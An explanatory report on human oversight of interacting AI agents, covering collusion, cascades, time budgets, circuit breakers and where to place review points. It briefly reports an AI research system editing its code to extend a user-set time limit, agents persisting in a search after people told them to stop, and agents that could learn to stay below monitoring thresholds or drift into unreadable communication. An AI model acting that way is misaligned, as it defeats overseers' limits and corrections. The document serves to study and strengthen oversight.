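# Human oversight as protection against risks from interacting AI systems

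## What human oversight of interacting AI systems means

Human oversight of AI is any arrangement that lets people approve, interrupt or stop what an AI system does, or find out afterwards what it did and change it. Organisations now run several AI systems at once, and those systems pass work to each other, compete with each other and act on the same files, markets and machines. Their interactions can cause harm even when each system has passed its own safety tests. Most discussion of oversight concerns one person checking one system, such as a clerk who checks a payment proposed by a model. When several systems interact, a clerk who checks one step at a time may approve every step in a sequence that causes harm.

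The harm from interacting AI systems is often small, such as a wasted afternoon or a wrongly booked flight. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm that is hard or impossible to reverse. Anyone who designs or evaluates oversight for catastrophic risk needs to know what kind of failure the human overseer has to catch and which systems the overseer can reach.

### Agents and multi-agent systems

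An AI agent is an AI system that plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this loop to distinguish an agent from a language model that answers a single question. They work at Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, and wrote their framework for Australia's industry department. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions, such as sending an email or running a command, and feeds the results back to it. An approval step usually belongs in that software, which can hold an action until a person approves it.

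A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know, regardless of who owns them. They can do this without exchanging messages, for example by writing to the same folder or bidding in the same market.

An organisation can easily own a multi-agent system without noticing. Reid and colleagues talked to people at insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that by mid-2026 few organisations were connecting agents to each other on purpose. Coding tools were the main exception, since they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. But different employees' assistants could already interact through shared documents and calendars. And a company that builds a service agent for human customers has a multi-agent system as soon as a customer sends their own agent, which the company doesn't control.

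### How interaction failures arise

An interaction failure is a harmful outcome caused by how AI systems act on one another, and it can happen even when no single system is faulty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

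Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this by giving two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, extra training on driving rules. One copy learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Faced with the same road scenes, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, even though each model followed its own rule correctly. Models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. The researchers expect such failures to fade as models get better at communicating and at predicting each other, except where there is no time to communicate.

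They are less hopeful about conflict, in which agents with different goals end up with a result that is worse than one they could all have had. Their example is GovSim, a set of simulations in which Piatti and colleagues had groups of language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Better models may not fix this, because what is good for each agent differs from what is good for the group, and a more capable agent may just be better at pursuing its own interests.

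Collusion is cooperation at someone else's expense. Many German petrol stations adopted automatic pricing software from 2017, and the economist Stephanie Assad and colleagues measured how the stations' profit margins changed. In local markets with two sellers, margins rose by 28%, according to the 2020 version of the study, which Hammond and colleagues use. Reid and colleagues, who cite the version published in 2024, put the rise at roughly 36% where there were two or three sellers. These programs were much simpler than today's agents and could not communicate with each other; each responded to prices it could observe. To a manager approving one station's price changes, the changes would have looked sensible.

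A cascade is an error that passes from system to system and grows or spreads as it goes. Hammond and colleagues class it as something that makes other failures more likely, since it comes from the agents' mistakes rather than their goals, but for a person on duty it is a failure in its own right. In one of the best-described cases, from mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. One of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name, and every agent that then came across the file acted as if the list were real. Reid and colleagues report that the agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist, and stopped only when a person stepped in to end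 the search.

These mechanisms are well documented, but little is known about how often they occur in ordinary use or how often they lead to serious harm. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from agents misunderstanding each other or withholding information. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes the evidence from deployed systems as limited.

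### In the loop, on the loop and afterwards

People can oversee an agent's action before, during or after it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the systems act by themselves while a person watches and can intervene. In after-the-fact review, people go through logs, complaints or incident reports and correct the result or change the system.

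When the person is distracted, a system with a human in the loop waits for them, while one with a human on the loop carries on. Waiting is usually the safer default, but a power station that waits for permission to start can cause a shortage.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw a different distinction, between control and oversight. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or while a system runs to prevent failures, such as a hard limit on an infusion pump's dose. Oversight either works at the level of policy and management or comes after the event, and much of it consists of detecting failures, repairing the damage and giving people reasons to do better next time. They add that oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to some form of control. For example, an alarm protects people only if someone who hears it can shut the valve.

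These two classifications do not match exactly. Manheim and Homewood treat live monitoring as "active oversight" and use "on the loop" only for the part in which people fix failures they have already identified. They also concede that some labels are a matter of choice. An inspector at the end of an automated production line can count as an overseer of the line, or as a human in the loop of a larger system that includes the inspector. In everyday use, "human oversight" covers all of this, including vetoes and stop buttons. This loose usage does little harm as long as somebody can state what each person in the arrangement is able to prevent.

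Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person's job is to approve a decision that the software has in effect already made, which gives an automated process "a veneer of human oversight". They accept that a human in the loop can provide effective control, but they want the designer to make a substantive argument that it does so in the system at hand. They also say that oversight is meaningful only if the overseer understands the system's inputs and outputs, its parts, and how the parts interact. Understanding the interactions may be a small task with a single agent, but it could be most of the overseer's job with forty.

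### Controls on one agent and controls on the group

A single-agent control is a safeguard that applies to one agent at a time. Examples include safety training, testing before release, limits on an agent's permissions, and automated checks, in which a model or rule allows or blocks an agent's action without asking a person.

A system-level control applies to the links between agents or to the whole group. Reid and colleagues want such controls because agents that each pass their own tests can still fail as a group, and they list many. Agents can pass each other fixed forms instead of free text, so that a missing field stops the process when a vague sentence would not have. A shutdown order to a lead agent can pass down to every agent it has started. A market platform can pause all trading when participants' combined behaviour crosses a threshold.

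Human oversight can be either a single-agent or a system-level control, a difference that the phrase "human in the loop" tends to obscure. A reviewer who sees only one agent's requests, one at a time, is another single-agent control and misses the same things the others miss. The manager at the German petrol station is in that position. A supervisor who can see what all the agents are doing together, and can halt them together, is a system-level control. For interaction failures, this difference probably matters more than whether the person is in the loop or on the loop.

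### Who governs the agents

How much of a group of AI agents a person can see and stop depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the least governance that any two agents in them share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Its staff have the authority to set every permission, read every log and switch everything off, but their attention is limited. The agents produce more activity than people can read, and the reasoning behind a decision is scattered across several agents' logs.

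Federated governance means that several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, as in an online marketplace or an electricity exchange. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. Two national regulators and two air traffic control systems handle the flight, but it is routine because they all work within one international framework. Under federated governance, a person can still stop their own organisation's agents, but they cannot look inside other firms' agents or switch them off. They also may not be able to see a pattern that runs across all the firms, such as prices rising in step.

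Actions also become harder to undo. Once an agent has closed a deal with another firm or sent it data, its owner cannot reverse the step alone, and the remedies (asking the other firm, a dispute procedure, a court) work at human speed. The shared rules can restore some control by requiring firms to report incidents to each other, imposing a cooling-off period before deals take effect, or setting up monitoring of the whole market. But an organisation has to negotiate these measures before trouble starts.

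In open environments such as the public internet, agents meet unknown counterparties, and no one has the authority to order them all to stop. People can set limits only on their own agents, such as what they may connect to, how much they may spend, and whom they must refuse to deal with. If a failure spreads through several platforms, no single operator can stop it, and Reid and colleagues note that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for trying. They also warn that agents in these environments may drift into forms of communication that people cannot read, with nobody responsible for preventing it. Much of their chapter is about future conditions that nobody has yet observed at scale, but the loss of authority is not speculative, because no one is in charge of an open environment.

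In principle, an organisation chooses its setting when it decides where to deploy. But a company leaves the first setting without deciding to if a customer sends an agent to its help desk.

### The case for a person, and the doubt

Bengio and colleagues argue for human oversight where a wrong decision can do significant harm, as in finance, healthcare or policing. A chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent acts directly, so people have fewer chances to intervene. Designing the system to work together with people gives them another chance. Bengio and colleagues also list human-in-the-loop design among the ways to keep critical services going when an AI system fails because of an attack, an error or unexpected behaviour. Another reason for oversight is accountability. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can punish an AI system or make it answer for what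 it did, so somebody else has to be accountable for it.

Bengio and colleagues write that having a human in the loop is "often impractical". Some decisions happen too fast for a human to take part, and in other cases human error and bias add to the machine's errors instead of correcting them. People in the loop also tend to show automation bias, which means trusting an automated system's output more than the evidence warrants.

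The case for human oversight rests on how much is at stake, while the doubts concern speed and attention. Both can be true, since higher stakes do not slow a system down or make a tired reviewer more alert. Interaction between agents worsens both problems because more agents generate more to review, and an error can pass through several of them before anyone has read the first message. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most measures for making society more resilient to AI failures work, and they count human-in-the-loop design among those measures. A firm that cites "a human in the loop" as its protection is therefore relying on a measure that, in general, has not been shown to work or to fail.

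For a particular system, people can reduce the doubt about oversight by measuring the things it depends on. One is the time budget, the time between the first sign of a failure and the point after which stopping it no longer prevents the harm. Another is the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer or an automated check blocks, which can be low even when reviewers are conscientious. An organisation can estimate the catch rate by placing known bad actions, called seeded errors, among the real actions.

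### A power company with 40 agents

A fictional power company shows how these elements work together. It runs 40 AI agents. Some forecast customer demand and wind and solar supply, others bid in the electricity market, and the rest handle dispatch, which means telling power stations and batteries when to run. The agents deal with those of five other firms under the market's common rules, and they send the company's staff 1,200 approval requests a day. Parts of this example already exist. Reid and colleagues mention Tesla's Autobidder, which automatically places market bids for a large battery in South Australia.

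The disaster to avoid on a power grid is a chain of disconnections. Overloaded equipment disconnects itself to avoid damage, and the electricity it was carrying shifts to other lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. If someone interrupts the sequence early, only one district loses power for a while. Otherwise the outage spreads to a whole region, including its hospitals and water pumps, and restoring power is slow.

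Suppose a forecasting agent underestimates demand on a cold evening. The bidding agents rely on the forecast and offer too little power, and the dispatch agents follow the bids and leave a power station switched off. This is a cascade, though a modest one so far. But the other five firms' agents have used the same weather data and made similar choices. When demand peaks that evening, all six firms try to make up the shortfall by importing power over the same transmission line. Each firm's purchase is reasonable on its own, but together they overload the line. This second stage is a conflict over a shared resource, and Reid and colleagues give transmission line capacity as one example of such a conflict.

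The company's staff could have approved every step, because each bid matched the forecast and each dispatch order matched the bids. Its 40 agents form 780 possible pairs, not counting pairs with other firms' agents, but the staff see the 1,200 requests one agent and one action at a time.

The company has full authority over its own 40 agents, and a supervisor who spots the problem can pause them all. The supervisor has no control over the other five firms' agents, which will keep drawing power over the line. Pausing the 40 might even do harm if some of them were about to start the power station that the grid needs.

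## Checking whether a person could act in time

A supervisor who can pause all 40 of the power company's agents protects the grid only if the pause takes effect before the line overloads. The company can check this before the system goes live by estimating how long the supervisor's response would take and comparing that estimate with the time budget.

### The stages of a response

The response starts when an alarm or a person detects the first sign of trouble. The supervisor then has to understand what is happening, at least well enough to know which agents are involved, and decide what to do. Finally, the decision has to take effect, which can take longer than pressing a button if the agents need to withdraw bids from the market.

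Suppose the alarm takes 30 seconds to reach the supervisor, who then needs two minutes to work out why imports are rising and another minute to decide to stop the agents. The agents take 30 seconds to withdraw their bids, so the whole response takes four minutes. These figures are invented and optimistic, since the supervisor might be on the phone when the alarm goes off. A company should time the whole response in drills with its own staff, because timing only the agents' withdrawal would miss three and a half of the four minutes in this example. It should also plan around the slow responses, since a response that is fast enough on average will sometimes be too late.

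### How fast a shared error can grow

When agents react to one another, each reaction can make the next one larger. A simple model of this is

H(T) = H0 × g^(T/τ)

where H0 is the size of the error at the start and H(T) is its size after time T. The Greek letter τ (tau) stands for the length of one round of mutual reaction, and g is the factor by which the error grows in each round. If g is 1.5, the error grows by half every round. If g is below 1, the error dies out without anyone's help.

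To find the time budget, set H(T) equal to the largest error the system can bear, L, and solve for T:

T = τ × ln(L/H0) / ln(g)

In the running example, the bad forecast leads the company's agents to import 5 megawatts (MW) more than planned over the shared line. Other firms' agents see less spare capacity and buy early to secure their own supply, and the company's agents respond by buying more. The unplanned flow grows 1.5 times every 10 seconds, and the line can safely carry 1,000 MW of it. The flow can therefore grow 200-fold before it reaches the limit, which takes ln(200)/ln(1.5), or about 13 ten-second rounds (131 seconds). The supervisor needs 240 seconds, so the company's human on the loop cannot prevent the overload even by doing everything right.

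Suppose the market's rules let agents revise their purchases only once every 60 seconds. The error still takes about 13 rounds to reach the limit, but those rounds now last about 13 minutes. At the end of the supervisor's four minutes, the unplanned flow is about 25 MW.

The formula also shows which improvements are worth paying for. The time budget grows in proportion to τ, but only with the logarithm of the safe limit. Doubling the capacity of the line, which would be a large construction project, adds 17 seconds. Early detection matters because the error stays small for most of the time it takes to reach the limit. When an alarm goes off at 100 MW, 74 of the 131 seconds have already passed, and an alarm at 500 MW leaves 17.

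### Where the model fails

Real errors eventually stop growing. After four minutes of 10-second rounds, the formula gives about 84,000 MW, but the agents would run out of money or electricity to buy long before that. The model therefore cannot predict how bad a failure will finally get. It also underestimates the time available if growth levels off below the safe limit.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows g in advance. Records from ordinary days may show errors dying out, but the same agents could react much more strongly when supply is short. In the example, a g of 1.25 gives 237 seconds and a g of 2 gives 76. A designer who can't narrow the range should plan for the shortest time.

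The model fails completely for sudden jumps, such as the disconnection of a neighbouring line, and the time budget may then run out while the unplanned flow is still well below 1,000 MW. The time budget also runs out early if the remedy is slow. A supervisor who has to start a power station to relieve the line must act several minutes before the limit.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. This became the best-known case of trading programs reacting to one another, though the programs were much simpler than today's AI agents. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated together, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of their report.

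At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The likely buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and rarely hold positions for long. They soon resold contracts, which increased the trading volume and so made the fund company's program sell faster.

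The price fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. Then the high-frequency traders began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In about 15 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell another 1.7%. The decline sped up from less than 1% to nearly 7% a minute. Anyone who had used the first four minutes to estimate how much time was left to act would have greatly overestimated it.

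At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. Five seconds is too short for a person to read a screen and reach a decision, and the pause didn't depend on anyone doing so. The pause didn't stop the fund company's program, which kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51. A single event cannot prove that the price would have kept falling without the pause, but the regulators concluded that pausing a market can be an effective way to give people time to reassess and programs time to reset.

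The same fund company had made a sale at least this large within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. The company's choice of how to sell largely determined how much time anyone would have to intervene.

### Knight Capital

In another trading failure two years later, people had much more time to act but could not use it. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US broker, sent millions of unintended orders to the market over about 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

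Knight used eight servers to send its customers' orders to exchanges. A technician installed new software on seven of them but missed the eighth, which still held old code that kept trading after it had filled an order. That code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. This was a fault in one firm's software rather than an interaction failure, but the case is useful here because every stage of the human response went wrong.

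The first sign of the error came at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began sending emails that named it. A group of Knight's staff received 97 of these emails before trading started, but Knight had not set them up as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. If someone had understood the first email, Knight could have fixed the server before the market opened.

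After the opening, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one account. The account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. The monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy and didn't display the account's $2 million limit. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff searched for the cause while the system kept trading. They made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, because those servers then began running the old code as well.

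A longer time budget would probably not have saved Knight, since its staff were stuck trying to understand the problem. A rule to disconnect when an account passes its limit lets people stop first and find the cause afterwards. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking clear guidance of this kind and for not linking its financial limits to an automatic block on orders. Stopping first is a good rule where stopping is safe, as it is for a broker's orders but not for every agent at the power company.

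### Ways to create time

If a person's response takes longer than the time budget, the designer can try to shorten it, but people can only act so fast. The other option is to slow the system down with automatic pauses, rate limits or delayed execution.

With an automatic pause, software halts activity when a measurement crosses a threshold, and a person then decides whether and how to restart it. People are better used for this decision than for detecting the error or making the first stop, because the error has stopped growing by then. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes how AI companies monitor agents on this principle, calling in a person when an agent crosses a threshold. It adds that such measures typically cover a single model or one company's agents.

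A rate limit caps how often agents may act or how much they may do in a given time. The 60-second rule in the example limits how often they act. The company could instead cap the increase in unplanned imports at 50 MW a minute. At worst, the error would then grow in a straight line and take about 20 minutes to reach 1,000 MW, whatever the value of g. The cap has to cover the whole group, because 40 agents each limited to 50 MW a minute could together add 2,000 MW a minute. It would also have to cover the other five firms, which the company cannot arrange alone.

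Delayed execution holds each action for a fixed time, during which a person can cancel it. Unlike an approval step, it lets the action go ahead if nobody objects.

Slowing a system down has drawbacks. It delays the order to start a power station along with the harmful purchases, unless someone has exempted that order. Agents that act once a minute also act on older information and may take bigger steps to compensate. That would raise g, so the 13 minutes in the example hold only if the agents don't do this. In a military crisis, a side may also fear that slowing down would give its opponent an advantage.

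US stock exchanges now combine price limits with trading pauses. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016), by two SEC economists, explains the rules. Each share can trade only within a band around its recent average price. If the best available offers stay at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses everywhere for at least five minutes. The band slows a sudden fall, and the pause gives traders time to find out whether there is a good reason for it.

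### When a pause makes things worse

A pause in one place can move a disturbance somewhere else, as happened on the day of the Flash Crash. At about 2:45 p.m., many trading firms' systems paused automatically because prices had moved too far, as the firms intended. People at each firm then considered whether it was safe to continue. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. According to MarketWatch, a significant number of firms withdrew from the market completely, and others went back to trading by hand but could keep up with only some of their shares. Each firm's caution made sense, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some for as little as a penny. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled these trades after the market closed.

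Trading on 24 August 2015 severely tested the pauses that regulators had introduced after the Flash Crash. Share prices fell sharply at the opening, and the New York Stock Exchange, which opens trading partly by hand on volatile days, was slow to start. By 9:35, five minutes after the official opening, trading had begun in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to the SEC's research note, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints in part. Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves, were already trading, and their prices plunged while many of the shares they held had no current price.

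The falls set off 1,278 trading pauses that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. After trading in a fund resumed, its price would move sharply again and trigger another pause.

How much of the damage the safeguards caused is less clear. InvestmentNews also notes extreme swings in a fund that follows the Nasdaq-100, although all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy found that the price swings in exchange-traded funds came from a surge in trading and a shortage of standing offers to buy and sell. Those conditions could have caused trouble with or without pauses. The day's events are good evidence that pauses can fail to calm a market, but weaker evidence that they made the swings worse.

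One safeguard, a 15-minute pause of the whole US stock market when the S&P 500 falls 7%, did not operate. The largest fund that follows the index fell 7.8%, but the official index showed a fall of only 5.2% because it used the previous Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet started trading in New York. An automatic pause that relies on old data can fail to trigger during an emergency that traders can see.

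Pauses can also do harm before they begin. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market in which prices become more volatile as they approach the level that triggers a halt, which makes the halt more likely. Some investors sell early to avoid being stuck with shares they can't sell. The paper also reports patterns consistent with this "magnet effect" in real trading data. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how China introduced a market-wide halt at a fall of 5% in January 2016. The market hit that threshold on two of the first four days, and China soon abolished the rule. AI agents that can predict a pause might likewise rush to act before it.

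Defenders of pauses can reply that these are design faults. After August 2015 the US exchanges proposed changing how trading restarts, and the SEC approved the change in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017). Previously, other trading venues could resume trading in a share after ten minutes even if its main exchange had not. Under the new rules they generally have to wait for the main exchange, and nobody may trade the share without a price band. NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12* explains that if buyers and sellers are still too far apart, the main exchange extends the pause and widens the range of prices at which trading may reopen. The exchanges expected fewer repeat pauses, which is plausible because the changes address the way trading had restarted in 2015.

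Hui Chen, an economist who worked on the magnet-effect study, told Vereckey that a threshold should allow for a market's normal swings and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorder as well as falling prices. In the power company's case, pausing purchases on the overloaded line alone could shift the same purchases to the next line. The market operator would need to use live measurements to pause purchases on all the lines serving the region, then bring the agents back in a planned order.

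### What financial authorities say about AI agents

In 2026 central banks began to treat interacting AI agents as a possible threat to financial stability. In April the Bank of England told Parliament that it was testing for "herding", in which agents sell together and deepen a market fall (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In June its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that keeping a human in the loop for every agent action was unlikely to be realistic (Banking Exchange, *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*). The Bank was considering market-wide circuit breakers or "kill switches" that would halt trading if faulty AI systems threatened the financial system (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*).

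Some of the Bank's own advisers doubt that such switches would be enough. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion of whether agents might shorten decision times so much that existing kill switches and circuit breakers struggle to keep up. Some members also worried that a kill switch could interrupt a critical service. Most of this is preparation for the future. Banking Exchange cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms already used AI agents, but says many uses are still in lower-risk areas.

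US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November that AI agents could speed up bank runs by moving deposits faster than banks can respond (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). The time a bank has to respond would then depend on its customers' agents. The bank could delay withdrawals to give its staff time to act, but agents that expected a delay would have a reason to withdraw sooner.

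## Choosing which decisions go to a person

Even when a person has enough time to act, a designer has to choose which decisions to send them. Agents lose much of their value if people must review every action, as Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a laboratory that tests coding agents. They see the design problem as deciding where to put "friction", meaning points at which a person can inspect, redirect or halt the work. With one agent, those points can come before the person hands over the task, once the agent has a plan, during the work, or at the output. With a group of agents, a person can also oversee the links between them and their combined actions.

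### Single actions

A person who approves actions one at a time can catch an action that is dangerous in itself, such as an order to cut off a hospital's electricity. This works badly when harm comes from the combined effect of many actions that are each reasonable.

Suppose 25 of the power company's 40 agents can buy electricity over the shared line, which can safely carry 1,000 MW of unplanned imports. Reviewers refuse any purchase above 50 MW. If each of the 25 agents buys 45 MW, every purchase passes and the total is 1,125 MW. A limit of 40 MW would prevent this, but it would also block a safe 300 MW purchase on a day when the other agents are buying nothing. And if the other five firms have 25 buying agents each, the limit would have to be below 7 MW. No fixed limit on single purchases works well, because whether a purchase is safe depends on what everyone else is buying.

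Reid and colleagues describe the same problem in an ordinary office. A team of agents shares a daily allowance of paid calls to an outside service. Each agent uses the service whenever it helps with its own task, so the allowance runs out early and all the agents stall, including those that used little. An investigator may later find no decisive mistake in the records, a problem Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation. Better record-keeping doesn't solve it, because the agents caused the harm together.

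### Plans, hand-offs and permissions

A person who reviews a whole plan can see how its steps fit together. If one agent plans to close a power station for maintenance while another plans to use its output, a reviewer who has both plans can spot the clash before the station closes. There is also some evidence that users reject plans more often than single actions.

But agents revise their plans as they work. Passi and Singh give the example of The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments exceeded the limit during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Approval therefore needs to lapse when an agent departs from the approved plan, so ordinary software has to compare the agent's actions with that plan.

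A person who reviews hand-offs, where one agent passes information or a task to another, can catch missing information and misunderstandings and stop a cascade early. In the power company's case, the hand-off from the forecasting agent to the bidding agents was the last point where a person could have fixed the error by correcting a single number. After that, the error was in dozens of bids. Reviewing hand-offs doesn't reveal how agents affect each other without exchanging messages, as the German petrol stations' pricing programs did.

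Permission changes include a higher spending limit, access to a new tool, or the right to start more agents. They are usually rarer than actions and their effects last longer, so they deserve a person's time. But agents can also combine permissions they already have. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", an agent that carries out a forbidden request because it assumes the requesting agent had the authority to ask. No permission changes in this case, so no person is consulted. Reid and colleagues propose checking authority again at every sensitive action and tracing it back to the person the work is for.

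### The organisation's boundary and the group's total

It makes sense to have a person approve messages, bids and payments before they leave the organisation, because the organisation may be unable to reverse them alone afterwards. This review can catch a cascade among internal agents before it reaches anyone else, whichever agent started it. It misses harm that stays inside, such as a dispatch agent leaving a power station switched off. The reviewer also can't see that five other firms are about to send the same order.

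For the 25 purchases, software can add up the total and call a person when it reaches a threshold of, say, 600 MW. Nobody has to know in advance which agent will cause trouble. Reid and colleagues advise shared platforms to keep such thresholds secret from participants so that their agents don't learn to stay just below them.

Totals also miss some problems. One wrong order to disconnect a substation barely changes the day's count of orders, and failing to start a power station doesn't affect any total until there is a shortage. A single firm's total leaves out other firms' purchases, which only the market operator can see.

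### Where to look among 780 links

The company's 40 agents form 780 possible pairs, too many for people to review. If every message had to pass through one coordinating agent, only 39 links would remain, and a person could watch the coordinator. Experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether errors stop at such a coordinator.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, covering 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements. Each arrangement had the same tools and computing budget. In the independent arrangement, agents worked alone and software simply joined their outputs together. In the centralised one, a coordinator assigned the work and cross-checked the results. In the decentralised one, agents debated with each other. The hybrid arrangement combined a coordinator with some debate between agents.

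| Arrangement | Error amplification in the logs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The figure of 17.2 estimates the extra computing work that coordination failures caused. The task failure rate rose much less, by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, according to Kim and colleagues. Once they allowed for other features of the systems, error amplification did not significantly predict performance. The stronger evidence for using a coordinator is that it reduced particular mistakes. Agents left out context they needed in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently and 8.3% when a coordinator combined their work.

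Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found the opposite danger. They planted one false claim in a group of agents and measured how many later repeated or relied on it. The claim reached 100% of agents in the centralised arrangement and 98% in the decentralised one. In a layered arrangement, where work moves forward in stages, it reached 92%, or 82% if agents in the same layer could also talk to each other.

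Their mathematical model helps to show what a check on messages can achieve. While few agents hold the error, the number who hold it grows in each round by a factor of roughly

g = 1 − δ + β × ρ

Here β (beta) is the chance that a message containing the error convinces the agent that receives it, δ (delta) is the chance that an agent drops the error, and ρ (rho) measures how densely the agents are connected. The value of ρ is 39 if all 40 agents exchange messages with each other, and about 6.2 if they all communicate through one hub.

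For the decentralised arrangement, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, so agents rarely dropped the error. These values would give a g of about 15 for the company's fully connected agents and 3.3 for agents around a hub. A check that blocked nine out of ten bad messages would cut these to 2.4 and 1.2. The error would still spread, but much more slowly around the hub, giving people more time to stop it. These numbers are only a rough guide, because β may differ in a real company. For a hub, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.67, which would give a g of about 5 without the check and 1.4 with it.

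The two sets of results are compatible if a hub's effect depends on what it does with the information it receives. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a coordinator can contain an error by comparing the agents' work with independent evidence, or spread it by sending one false premise to all the agents. A person stationed at a hub therefore needs a source of information other than the hub's own summary.

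Where the error enters also matters a great deal. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) reports tests of six multi-agent workflows on questions from HotpotQA, a standard question-answering test. When the error was in the input that all the agents shared, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When it was in one agent's input, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. With one model, the fully connected group's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when the shared input was wrong. For the power company, having a person check the weather data that every forecasting agent uses is therefore more useful than having them check any single forecast.

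A second route for information can also help. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tested disrupted messages in three arrangements of agents: a sequence, a hierarchy, and a flat arrangement with an extra direct path for evidence. The flat arrangement coped best, but its advantage was small if the fault occurred before the evidence reached the direct path. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives figures from 29,000 runs with similar arrangements. Under message faults, the flat one completed 53% of tasks and the others about 3%. In the same runs, 21% of failures produced no immediate signal, so a system that calls a person only when an agent reports a problem would miss those failures, at least at first.

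Reviewers should also check different things depending on how the agents are organized. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) found that layered systems tend to lose facts as information passes down the layers, while at a hub the coordinator's standard for checking work gradually stops matching what the agents are doing. At the end of the power company's chain, a reviewer could compare dispatch orders with the original demand data. At a hub, the reviewer would do better to look at what the coordinator accepts and rejects.

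### Hand-offs that stop when a field is missing

Software can check many hand-offs by itself if agents use fixed forms instead of free text. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes an accurate summary to a booking agent, but the summary doesn't mention where the contractor is travelling from or which class of ticket to buy. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office, as travellers usually are, and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport.

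With a form, the fields for departure airport and cabin class would be empty, so the booking agent would stop and the chatbot would have to ask the contractor. This is an efficient use of the contractor's time, because they only supply two facts that no agent has and don't need to approve the rest of the booking.

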